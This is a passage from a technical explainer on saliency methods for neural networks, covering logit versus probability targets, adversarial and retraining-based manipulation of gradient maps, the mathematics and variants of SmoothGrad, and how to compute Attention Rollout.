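Differentiating the log-probability removes the shift. Writing *z* for the logits and *p* for the probabilities, the gradient for class *c* is:

∇log *p*_c = ∇*z*_c − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇*z*ⱼ

The probabilities sum to one, so any ∇*g* in the first term cancels the ∇*g* in the second. The gradient of the probability itself is this vector multiplied by *p*_c, so the two maps look the same once each is rescaled for display.

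This solves the problem of the shift, but the log-probability saturates when the model is confident. In the two-class example, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1) raises the probability of class 1 to 0.9997, and the gradient of its log-probability shrinks to about (0.001, −0.0003). Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects left over from training can easily dominate such small values.

The log-odds, log(*p*_c / (1 − *p*_c)), are a better target for a confident prediction. They equal the logit of class *c* minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The shift cancels here too, and their gradient is the log-probability's gradient divided by 1 − *p*_c. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits, whose gradient stays (3, −1) at any level of confidence. But dividing by 1 − *p*_c only restores the scale, so if noise has distorted the pattern, the distortion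 remains.

None of these targets prevents fluctuation either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a sine wave of height ε and frequency *m* to the loss changes the loss by at most ε, but can change each slope by as much as ε*m*. With a high enough frequency, the wave can change the map by any amount.

The map also depends on whether the target is a logit or a probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and the logit map of every other class. By the chain rule, the same holds for a plain gradient. Features that support the target and all other classes equally therefore cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the logit map for a class other than boxer also highlighted a boxer dog, but the probability map did not. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) likewise argues against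 maps that target a single logit, and bases its own on the model's full decision.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that explaining logits rather than probabilities led to better localisation, both for gradient methods and for methods that integrate gradients. This supports using logit maps to find what the model has detected in an image. A difference between logits, or the log-odds, is a safer choice for explaining why the model chose one class over another. Computing both kinds of map is worthwhile when the answer matters. If they disagree strongly, much of the logit map consists of features that also raise the rival classes' logits.

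### Changing the map by changing the image

Random noise disturbs a map, but deliberately chosen noise disturbs it much more. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most. They limited the change in each pixel value to 8 levels and kept only results with the same predicted label. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, which gives the search no direction to follow, so they replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. They then tested the altered images on the original network.

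On the 512 photographs, the attack damaged the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, and it hardly affected the network's confidence. In one case, the map for a correctly classified trailer truck highlighted a cloud above the truck instead. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but still vulnerable.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the maps match a target of their choice. They altered each image to minimise the distance between its map and the target, plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. For each of six methods, including the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that each one's map resembled that of another photograph. VGG-16's classification never changed, and the median change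 in its output was around 0.001. In one example, the map of an altered photograph shows a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

Imperceptible changes to the inputs can alter a gradient map because the score is curved and has many inputs. If a score depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts that sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. This total grows with the number of inputs, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the sum. Where the score is strongly curved, that can change the gradient's direction. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the much smaller images in CIFAR-10 were harder to manipulate.

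Smoother functions resist manipulation better. Dombrowski and colleagues proved this for networks that use the softplus function:

softplus(*x*) = (1/β) · log(1 + *e*^(β*x*))

The function is almost identical to a ReLU when β is large, and lowering β rounds off the corner. If an attacker moves the image without changing the network's output, the direction of the gradient can change by at most β·*C*·*d*, where *d* is the distance moved along the surface of constant output and *C* depends on the network's weights.

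They therefore suggest replacing the ReLUs with softplus units when computing the map, and report that a β of around 1 works well. This restored the original maps for manipulated images. SmoothGrad, which the next section covers, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Both held up much better than the plain methods, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. The drawback is that the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

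More recent attacks require less access. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changed gradient and Integrated Gradients maps in a single step using only a model's predictions and explanations, without its weights. It worked on both a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ResNet-18. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steered the maps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, while preserving the predictions.

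Training can help, though not reliably. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training usually made maps sparser and more stable when the input changed. But it could also make them less stable by another measure, so that the map changed noticeably even when a perturbation left the prediction the same. Adding a small block that smooths the network's internal feature maps improved stability across the datasets and architectures tested, and people rated the resulting explanations higher.

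### Changing the map by retraining the model

Someone who controls the model can alter its maps for every image at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who finds that an income classifier relies on race and sex and hides this from a regulator instead of fixing it. They reproduced this case with census data, where layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) at first gave race and sex high importance. After they retrained the model, it was essentially as accurate, but its maps no longer showed the bias.

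For images, they fine-tuned three pretrained networks to classify correctly while also producing a misleading map, such as one that highlights the frame of the picture. They trained against LRP maps because gradient maps were too noisy for the purpose. The gradient maps changed anyway. On 10,000 ImageNet validation images, with the gradient taken at a late layer, the results were:

| Network | Gradient maps fooled | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
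|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| ResNet50 | 81.1% | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 88.2% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

The new maps would be accurate if the retrained networks had really started to use different pixels. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 they had retrained so that its Grad-CAM maps hid the most important pixels. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the original map harmed the retrained network about as much as the original one, while following the new map did less harm than choosing pixels at random. The network was therefore still relying on much the same parts of the image, and the new map was wrong.

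*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why retraining can change a gradient map so much without changing the model's scores on real data. Real photographs lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. The data constrain the score along this surface, but its slope in directions off the surface can take any value. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in every real example. The scores 3*x*₁ and 103*x*₁ − 100*x*₂ then agree on all the data, yet their gradients are (3, 0) and (103, −100).

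Averaging over nearby inputs makes this kind of deception harder to achieve without losing accuracy. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 until its SmoothGrad maps were visibly wrong, its top-5 accuracy fell by around 10%, compared with about 1% in their other experiments. Adversarial training did not give this protection. When they retrained an adversarially trained ResNet50 to give misleading Grad-CAM maps, it kept both its accuracy and its resistance to adversarial images.

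## Computing SmoothGrad and why averaging changes the map

SmoothGrad replaces the slopes at one input with the average slopes over many noisy copies of it. For an image classifier, the procedure is:

1. Choose the output to explain, as for a vanilla gradient. Keep the same output for every copy, even if the noise changes the predicted class.
2. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies *n*.
3. Make each copy by adding an independent random number to every colour value of every pixel. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.
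4. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each copy.
5. Average the *n* gradient arrays, keeping the signs.
6. Reduce the three colour channels to one number per pixel and display the result, as for a vanilla gradient.

As a formula, with *S* for the score and εₖ for the noise in copy *k*:

SG(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∇*S*(*x* + εₖ)

People usually give σ as a share of the range of the input values. For pixel values from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10% means a σ of 25.5. If preprocessing rescales the values to between −1 and 1, the same noise level means a σ of 0.2. Using 0.2 on the unscaled values would add almost no noise, and the result would be close to a vanilla gradient.

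### The original experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They varied the noise level σ on five photographs of gazelles, using 50 noisy copies for each map. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to best balance the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the picture, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025.

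They then inspected a random sample of 200 photographs. SmoothGrad highlighted the object rather than the background more consistently than the vanilla gradient or Integrated Gradients did. Its advantage was greatest for objects against a uniform background. Guided backpropagation tended to fail on these images, though it otherwise gave the sharpest maps. For pictures with two recognisable objects, they made a map for each class, rescaled both and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods did.

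Smilkov and colleagues, who devised the method, made all of these judgements by eye because they had no ground truth to compare against. Such judgements are good evidence that the maps are plausible, but they do little to establish that the maps are faithful. The group also conceded that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

The SmoothGrad paper also reports that training networks on noisy images made the maps cleaner even without averaging, and that combining the two gave the most coherent maps. Training with noise can't help explain a network already trained without it, because retraining produces a different network.

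### The gradient of a blurred model

Let *S*_σ(*x*) be the average score over all possible noisy copies of *x*. Moving *x* slightly moves every copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average score equals the average of the slopes:

∇*S*_σ(*x*) = ∇E[*S*(*x* + ε)] = E[∇*S*(*x* + ε)]

Here E is the average over the noise, and SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as *n* grows. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state that SmoothGrad on one model is the vanilla gradient of a second model, the original convolved with Gaussian noise.

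The corners in a ReLU network don't stop the average slope from matching the slope of the blurred score, because a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one. But the score must not jump. If it steps from 0 to 1, its slope is zero on both sides of the step, so the average slope is zero even though the blurred score rises.

SmoothGrad blurs the score as a function of the pixel values. It does not blur the photograph or the finished heatmap. Blurring the heatmap would mix the values of neighbouring pixels.

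The average can also be understood without calculus. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the expected SmoothGrad map contains the weights of the linear function that best fits the scores of the noisy copies. Each weight is the covariance between an input value and the score, divided by σ². A SmoothGrad value of 3 therefore means that, across the noisy copies, the score tends to rise by 3 for each unit increase in the corresponding input value. A version of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered inputs, converges to the same map.

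SmoothGrad therefore describes the average slope in a neighbourhood of the input, and is a biased estimate of the slope at the input itself. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) makes this point about a related estimator of the same blurred gradient.

For an image, the noisy copies in this neighbourhood are far from the original. If the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, nearly every copy lies at a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, from the original. The map therefore describes how the network behaves on visibly grainy photographs rather than on the clean original.

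If the probability the network gives the target class collapses on the noisy copies, the map mostly shows how the network reacts to noise, so that probability is worth recording. Mehrpanah and colleagues tracked the uncertainty of a ResNet-50's predictions as they added noise. The uncertainty rose at first, but on ImageNet it eventually began to fall, probably because the pictures no longer resembled anything in the training data. The maps looked worse beyond that point, so the team set their maximum noise level just below it.

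The averaging that biases the map also makes it steadier. Agarwal and colleagues derived a limit on how fast the expected map can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the network's steepest slope divided by σ, so doubling σ halves the limit. For scores that stay within fixed bounds, such as probabilities, Wang and colleagues proved a limit that falls with σ². They also attacked the maps of two ResNets by slightly altering images from three datasets. On most measures, the averaged maps changed less than vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients did.

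*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) derives a similar limit, proportional to 1/σ, on how much a SmoothGrad map can change when the network's weights change, so a heavily smoothed map may be less useful for telling trained networks apart. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe a related distortion in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. It arises when a method smooths a map by replacing the network with a surrogate, and they call it an "explanation gap". ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and a smoothed map can hide this.

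### Removing a ripple

The score *S* = *x* + 0.01·sin(1000*x*), which illustrated fluctuating gradients in the previous section, shows what averaging can and cannot do. Its slope, 1 + 10·cos(1000*x*), swings between −9 and 11. Gaussian noise shrinks the ripple in the slope by a factor that depends only on σ:

average slope = 1 + 10·*e*^(−(1000σ)²/2)·cos(1000*x*)

| Noise level σ | Average slope at *x* = 0 | Range over all *x* |
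|---|---|---|
| 0 (vanilla gradient) | 11 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 7.07 | −5.07 to 7.07 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 throughout |

One full wave of the ripple is about 0.006 long. Noise with a σ of 0.001 mostly stays within a small part of a wave, so 61% of the ripple survives. With a σ of 0.005, the noisy copies are spread over several waves, and the peaks and troughs cancel.

That is the exact average, which would take infinitely many copies to compute. At a σ of 0.005, the slopes of the individual copies have a standard deviation of about 7.07, so the mean of 50 copies has a standard error of 7.07/√50, or 1.0. This standard error is as large as the slope itself, so about one run in six will get the sign wrong. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies.

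Speckle in a SmoothGrad map can therefore come from a σ too small to remove the ripple or from too few copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as a random approximation to a convolution, where σ determines the value that the average approaches and adding copies only brings the average closer to that value. Computing the map twice with different random noise is a simple way to distinguish the two causes. Extra copies will reduce whatever differs between the two maps, but they will not remove speckle that appears in both.

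Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give a standard formula for the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy. If the slope for one pixel always lies in a range of width *R*, the average will be within *t* of its exact value with probability 1 − δ if

*n* ≥ (*R*²/2*t*²) · ln(2/δ)

With 185 copies, the error is at most 10% of *R* with 95% probability. With 50 copies, the limit at the same probability is about 19% of *R*. These are worst-case limits, and the error in the ripple example is about half as large. For the map as a whole, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of copies needed grows with the square of the steepest slope but only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Their experiments needed far fewer copies than the theory required.

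Still, "little visible change beyond 50 copies" describes only how the map looks. Mehrpanah and colleagues needed an average of 256 copies per image before their estimate nearly stopped changing, though they were averaging squared gradients. Anyone who wants to rank pixels or read the sign of a single value should check convergence rather than rely on the usual 50 copies.

### Smoothing a saturated score

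Noise might also help with saturation by pushing some copies of the input back to where the score still changes with the input. The saturated score from the previous section, *S* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), has a slope of 1 below *x* = 1 and 0 above it, so the vanilla gradient at *x* = 2 is 0.

The average slope at *x* = 2 is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. This share is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is less than *z*. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses the same formula for a ReLU inside a network. If the value entering the unit varies around *z* with standard deviation σ, the unit's on/off switch averages to Φ(*z*/σ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as *z* increases.

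With σ = 0.5 the average slope is 0.02, and with σ = 1 it is 0.16. The map is no longer blank, but both values are far below the 1 that Integrated Gradients gives with a baseline of 0. These noise levels are also high. If *x* runs from 0 to 2, noise of 10% to 20% of that range means a σ of 0.2 to 0.4, and the average slope is at most 0.006.

Sampling error can still leave the map blank. With σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, only about one copy falls below 1 on average, and in roughly a third of runs none does. A larger σ distorts the model being explained. With σ = 1, the blurred score at *x* = 2 is 0.92 instead of 1, and the average slope at *x* = 0.5 is 0.69 instead of 1.

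SmoothGrad therefore reduces fluctuation in the gradient but does little about saturation, so the prediction may still depend on a feature that appears dark in the map.

### The noise level selects a band of frequencies

Mehrpanah and colleagues also use their picture of the score as a mixture of slow and fast waves to explain the effect of σ. Differentiating a wave sin(ω*x*) multiplies its height by its frequency ω. Gaussian averaging multiplies the height by *e*^(−σ²ω²/2), which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. SmoothGrad does both:

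gain at frequency ω = ω · *e*^(−σ²ω²/2)

The gain is largest at ω = 1/σ. It is small for very slow waves because they have little slope, and small for very fast ones because averaging over the noise cancels their slopes. SmoothGrad therefore acts as a band-pass filter, and the choice of σ determines which band of frequencies dominates the map.

Two reasonable choices of σ can then give contradictory maps. Suppose two inputs each have a range of 1, and the score is

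*S* = sin(*x*₁) + 0.2·sin(10*x*₂)

At (0, 0) the average slopes are:

| Noise level σ | Slope for *x*₁ | Slope for *x*₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | *x*₂ |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | *x*₂ |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.27 | *x*₁ |

The last two rows are the ends of the 10% to 20% range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. Both maps are correct. A very small change to *x*₂ affects the score more than an equal change to *x*₁, but changing *x*₂ can never move the score more than 0.2 from its starting value, while changing *x*₁ can move it further.

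Mehrpanah and colleagues show that changing σ also changes the maps of a real network, ResNet-50. Maps of the same photograph look visibly different, and some pixel values even change sign. They warn that users are tempted to adjust the settings until the map shows what they think it should.

To remove that temptation, they propose choosing σ by rule. The rule finds the filter that best matches the mix of frequencies in the classifier itself, as measured by cosine similarity. For Gaussian noise it comes down to a short recipe:

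1. Set the highest noise level to consider, just below the point where the model's uncertainty stops rising normally.
2. For each of a series of σ values up to that limit, average the squared gradients over noisy copies and add up the results over all pixels.
3. Multiply each total by σ^(5/2).
4. Use the σ with the largest product.

A search can set one noise level σ for a whole dataset, one for each image or even one for each pixel. Blending the image with noise during the search, instead of adding noise to it, keeps the overall scale of the input from growing.

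The theory behind the recipe assumes that averaging *squared* gradients suppresses fast waves, just as averaging signed gradients does, but the ripple example shows that this is not true in general. In that example, the average squared slope is 51 for every σ from 0.005 upwards, and 50 of that comes from the ripple. The product in step 3 would therefore keep growing with σ, and the recipe would return the highest σ on the list. The rule is better seen as a way to fix σ before looking at the map than as a way to find the correct value. Mehrpanah and colleagues define "optimal" only as extracting the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

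Their other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared-gradient maps over many noise levels instead of using a single σ. A companion map shows the noise level at which each pixel's value peaks. In one example, the values on an animal's nose peak at a higher noise level than those on the rest of its head. They take this to mean that the nose is a more stable feature for the model. They caution that these levels are not comparable between images, and the method takes a lot of computation.

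An easier precaution is to publish maps at two or three noise levels, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. A region that stays bright in all of them doesn't depend on the choice of σ. If a region appears in only one, the caption should give the σ that produced it.

### Smoothing as a series of higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the account above, namely that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original input and averaged the result. The odd powers of the noise cancel because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For a single input with slope *g*, this leaves

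average slope = *g* + (σ²/2)·*g*⁽²⁾ + (σ⁴/8)·*g*⁽⁴⁾ + …

where *g*⁽²⁾ and *g*⁽⁴⁾ are the second and fourth derivatives of the slope. They found no term in the series that looked like smoothing, only the original gradient and its higher derivatives. They therefore conjectured that higher derivatives have something to do with good explanations.

But the series is the smoothing, written in another form. In the ripple example with σ = 0.005, the rippling part of the slope becomes

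10·cos(1000*x*) · (1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5 + …)

The bracket sums to *e*^(−12.5), or about 0.000004, which is exactly the factor by which blurring shrinks the ripple. The higher derivatives cancel the fluctuation in the original gradient. The first few terms alone are useless here, because stopping after the third gives a slope of 667 at *x* = 0, when the true average is 1. Seo and colleagues are right only in that the network's own gradient stays as rough as it was.

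The series also requires the score to have many continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network's score does not. In the saturated example, the slope and all its derivatives are zero at *x* = 2, so the series gives an average slope of 0 for every σ, although the true value at σ = 1 is 0.16. Seo and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that neural networks can approximate any smooth function closely, but two functions can be close while their derivatives differ. The blurring account does not need this assumption. As *SmoothHess* (2023) points out, a ReLU network convolved with a Gaussian has derivatives of every order.

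### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Software that offers SmoothGrad may not compute the signed average. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the original open-source code squares each gradient by default before averaging, a variant the SmoothGrad paper does not describe. They call it SmoothGrad-Squared:

SG²(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ (∇*S*(*x* + εₖ))²

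with the square taken separately for each input value. Another variant, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced it and credit the idea to Jaime Smith. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, VarGrad equals SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of the signed SmoothGrad map.

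Adding a second input with a steady slope to the ripple example shows how much the choice matters. Let *S* = *x* + 0.01·sin(1000*x*) + 5*y*, with σ = 0.005 and enough copies to make sampling error negligible:

| What is averaged | Value for *x* | Value for *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Signed slopes (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 5 |
| Absolute slopes | 6.4 | 5 |
| Squared slopes (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 51 | 25 |
| Variance of slopes (VarGrad) | 50 | 0 |

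Raising *y* by 1 adds 5 to the score, and raising *x* by 1 adds about 1. Only the signed average ranks *y* first. The other three include the ripple in full because its positive and negative slopes no longer cancel.

Only the signed average is the gradient of a blurred model. The derivation works because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, which is no longer true with a square or an absolute value between them. Sarpong and Commey make this point about absolute values but then describe VarGrad as another estimate of a smoothed model's gradient. It can't be, because in the table the blurred model has a slope of 5 along *y* and VarGrad gives *y* zero.

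VarGrad measures how much a slope changes nearby, not how steep it is, so it gives zero to every input of a linear model, however large the weights. Seo and colleagues proved more generally that, when their Taylor series applies, VarGrad contains only higher derivatives and does not depend on the gradient at the input.

The squared average can still show features that the signed average misses. With *S* = *x*² at *x* = 0, the positive slopes of noisy copies to the right cancel the negative slopes of those to the left. The signed average is therefore zero for every σ, although any change to *x* raises the score. The average squared slope is 4σ². Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squares because noise that is symmetric around the input cancels the signed contribution of any part of the score that is also symmetric around it. A pixel already at its ideal value for a class would disappear from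 a signed map in the same way.

Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the signed average in the retraining tests described later. The two variants also produced similar maps, because for many images the average of the squared slopes is much larger than the square of their average, like 51 and 1 in the table. In those cases, the signed average is small compared with the spread of the slopes, so estimating it well takes many copies. Hooker and colleagues used 15, which gives a standard error of about a quarter of the slopes' standard deviation, so sampling error may account for part of the signed average's poor result.

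Which average to use depends on the question. The signed average shows whether increasing each input tends to raise or lower the score across the neighbourhood. The squared average shows where the score is steep, even if positive and negative gradients cancel in the signed average. A map displayed without signs should use the absolute value of the signed average, not the average of absolute values.

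### Cost, and noise on token embeddings

Fifty copies take fifty forward and fifty backward passes. Running them in batches saves time but uses more memory. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on a language model, processing fifty copies one after another would take about 5 seconds.

Applying SmoothGrad to a method that already needs many gradients multiplies the number of gradient computations by the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues got more coherent maps by averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input. With the settings of Hooker and colleagues, 25 steps along the path and 15 copies, one such map takes 375 gradient computations.

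Some methods approximate the average in a single pass. Dombrowski and colleagues suggested replacing ReLUs with softplus units. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged and soften only the on/off switches in the backward pass, using the gradual Φ curve or a similar one. This approximates the average over noisy inputs if the values entering the units vary independently of one another. They consider that assumption less plausible in layers with self-attention or normalisation, so in transformers they do not soften those layers further.

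For a language model, SmoothGrad adds noise to every value of every token embedding and otherwise works the same way. The derivation of the blurred model still holds because the network is a continuous function of its embeddings. Unlike a grainy photograph, which is still a photograph, a noisy embedding usually corresponds to no word, so the map describes the model's behaviour on inputs that no text could produce.

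The 10% to 20% rule does not carry over either, because Smilkov and colleagues derived it from images. A few extreme values can make the range of an embedding table misleading. If most values lie within 0.05 of zero but the extremes are −1 and 1, noise of 10% means a σ of 0.2, at least four times the size of most values. The length of the whole noise vector is a better guide. It is about σ times the square root of the embedding's dimension, or 64σ with 4,096 dimensions. If this is much longer than the typical distance between two tokens' embeddings, the noisy copies are unlike anything the model has processed. Here too, it is useful to check that the model still predicts the same token on most copies.

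The order of operations matters again when reducing each token's vector to one score. The gradient vectors should be averaged before taking the norm or the dot product with the embedding. Averaging the norms of the individual copies' gradients measures how steep the score typically is around the input, so ripples add to the result instead of cancelling out. For gradient × input, the averaged gradient should be multiplied by the original embedding. Multiplying each copy's gradient by its own noisy embedding adds a term unrelated to the token's contribution, equal to σ² times the sum of the blurred score's second derivatives over that token's embedding values.

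## Computing Attention Rollout

Attention Rollout estimates how much of each input token reaches a chosen vector at the top of a transformer, usually the CLS token's final vector. The last layer's attention weights are not enough to determine this, because each position already holds a mixture of tokens by then. A weight of 0.6 on the third position means the CLS token drew heavily on whatever that position contained, much of which may have come from other words. In the small verb-number model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the weights above the third layer were also nearly uniform, so they barely distinguished one word from another.

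Rollout traces the weights back to the input by multiplying the layers' matrices together:

1. Run the input forward once and store the attention matrix of every head in every layer. Some fast implementations of attention never store these matrices, so you may need to select a slower one.
2. In each layer ℓ, average the heads' matrices to get a single matrix *A*_ℓ.
3. Average this with the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to account for the residual connection: *Ã*_ℓ = ½*A*_ℓ + ½*I*.
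4. Multiply the results with the last layer leftmost: *R* = *Ã*_L ⋯ *Ã*₂ *Ã*₁.
5. Take the CLS row of *R*. For an image, leave out the CLS token's own entry, arrange the rest in the patch grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

The order of multiplication in step 4 matters. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, explains that each layer turns the token vectors *X* into *ÃX* under this model, so the first layer's matrix acts first and stands rightmost. Multiplying in the wrong order will not produce an error, because the matrices all have the same shape and the rows of the product still sum to one.

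Abnar and Zuidema say that attention rollout takes on the order of *d*·*n*² operations for *d* layers and *n* tokens, which holds for computing a single row of *R*. For a ViT with 12 layers and 197 tokens, multiplying the last layer's CLS row by one matrix at a time takes about 430,000 multiplications. Computing all of *R* by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 84 million, still very little next to the forward pass.

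### Three tokens and two layers

Suppose the input is a CLS token, which is token one, and two words, tokens two and three. The first layer's attention rows are:

| Position | Attention row | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Token one (CLS) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Token two | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| Token three | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.7) |

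In the second layer, the CLS row is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Rollout uses these three numbers to weight the rows in the table's last column:

0.6·(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) + 0.1·(0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.3·(0.15, 0.15, 0.7) = (0.53, 0.195, 0.275)

In the second layer, the raw attention weight on token three is three times the weight on token two. Rollout reduces this ratio to 1.4 because the representation at position three already contained some information from the other tokens.

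Without the residual term, the same calculation gives (0.32, 0.38, 0.30), and token two now ranks above token three. In the first layer, only 0.4 of the new content at position three comes from position three itself, compared with 0.8 for position two. With no residual term to carry the old vectors forward, most of what the CLS token later receives from position three comes from other tokens.

### A sum over paths

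Each entry of the product is a sum over all the paths that lead from an input token to the chosen vector. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Token three's 0.275 comes from three paths:

- through position one: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- through position two: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005
- through position three: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

In the 12-layer ViT, about 10²⁵ paths lead from each patch to the final CLS vector, and the matrix product sums their weights without listing the paths.

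Rola describes the product as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. A walker starts at the CLS token in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer, the walker stays at the same position with probability ½ and otherwise picks a position at random, using the attention weights as probabilities. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walker ends at that token.

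This reading assumes that layers combine tokens linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout omits the other transformations in a real layer, which come from value vectors, projections, normalisation and the MLP. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, point out that rollout uses the matrices that actually route information in the model, but that the model itself never averages its heads or multiplies attention matrices across layers.

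### How much weight to give the residual connection

The ½ in step 3 comes from the simplifying assumption that attention returns *AV* for token vectors *V*. The layer's output would then be *V* + *AV* = (*I* + *A*)*V*. Each row of *I* + *A* sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix. This weights attention and the residual connection equally in every layer of every model.

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the balance directly. They took each token's vector after attention, the residual connection and normalisation, split it into a part from the token itself and a part from the other tokens, and compared the lengths of the two parts. On Wikipedia text, the share from other tokens averaged 19% in BERT-base and 16% in RoBERTa-base, a similar model, whereas the ½ rule implies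 49% and 48%. Within BERT-base the share ranged from 1% to 61%, so no single constant fits every token and layer.

The gap compounds with depth. If a token keeps 81% of itself in each of 12 layers, about 8% of its final vector has stayed at its position throughout. If it keeps 51%, only 0.03% has.

In the worked example, the choice changes the scores like this:

| Weight on attention | Token one (CLS) | Token two | Token three |
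|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.781 | 0.079 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.530 | 0.195 | 0.275 |
| 1 (no residual) | 0.320 | 0.380 | 0.300 |

Here the two words swap places only when the weight on attention exceeds 5/6. In real models, a more accurate weight can change the ranking much more. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and compared rollout's ranking of the tokens with a ranking by gradient × input. For the corrected version, they removed each token's attention to itself and gave the other tokens the share they had measured for that token and layer. The average rank correlations were:

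| Residual weight | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fixed at ½ | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The fixed ½ was no better than leaving out the residual connection. The table shows how well rollout agrees with gradient × input, not how accurate it is, because gradient × input is not ground truth. But the corrected version used no gradients, so its agreement with gradient × input was not built in.

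The correct weight also depends on the architecture. Rola notes that the image model DINOv2 multiplies the output of each attention step by learned factors before adding it to the old vector, so the true weight isn't ½ even in principle.

### Combining the heads

Averaging the heads is convenient because the rows of the average still sum to one. Multiplying the averaged matrices gives the same result as computing a separate product for every possible sequence of heads, one head per layer, and averaging those products. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, there are about nine trillion sequences, all weighted equally. *GMAR* (2025) argues that heads differ in importance, and uses gradients to weight them.

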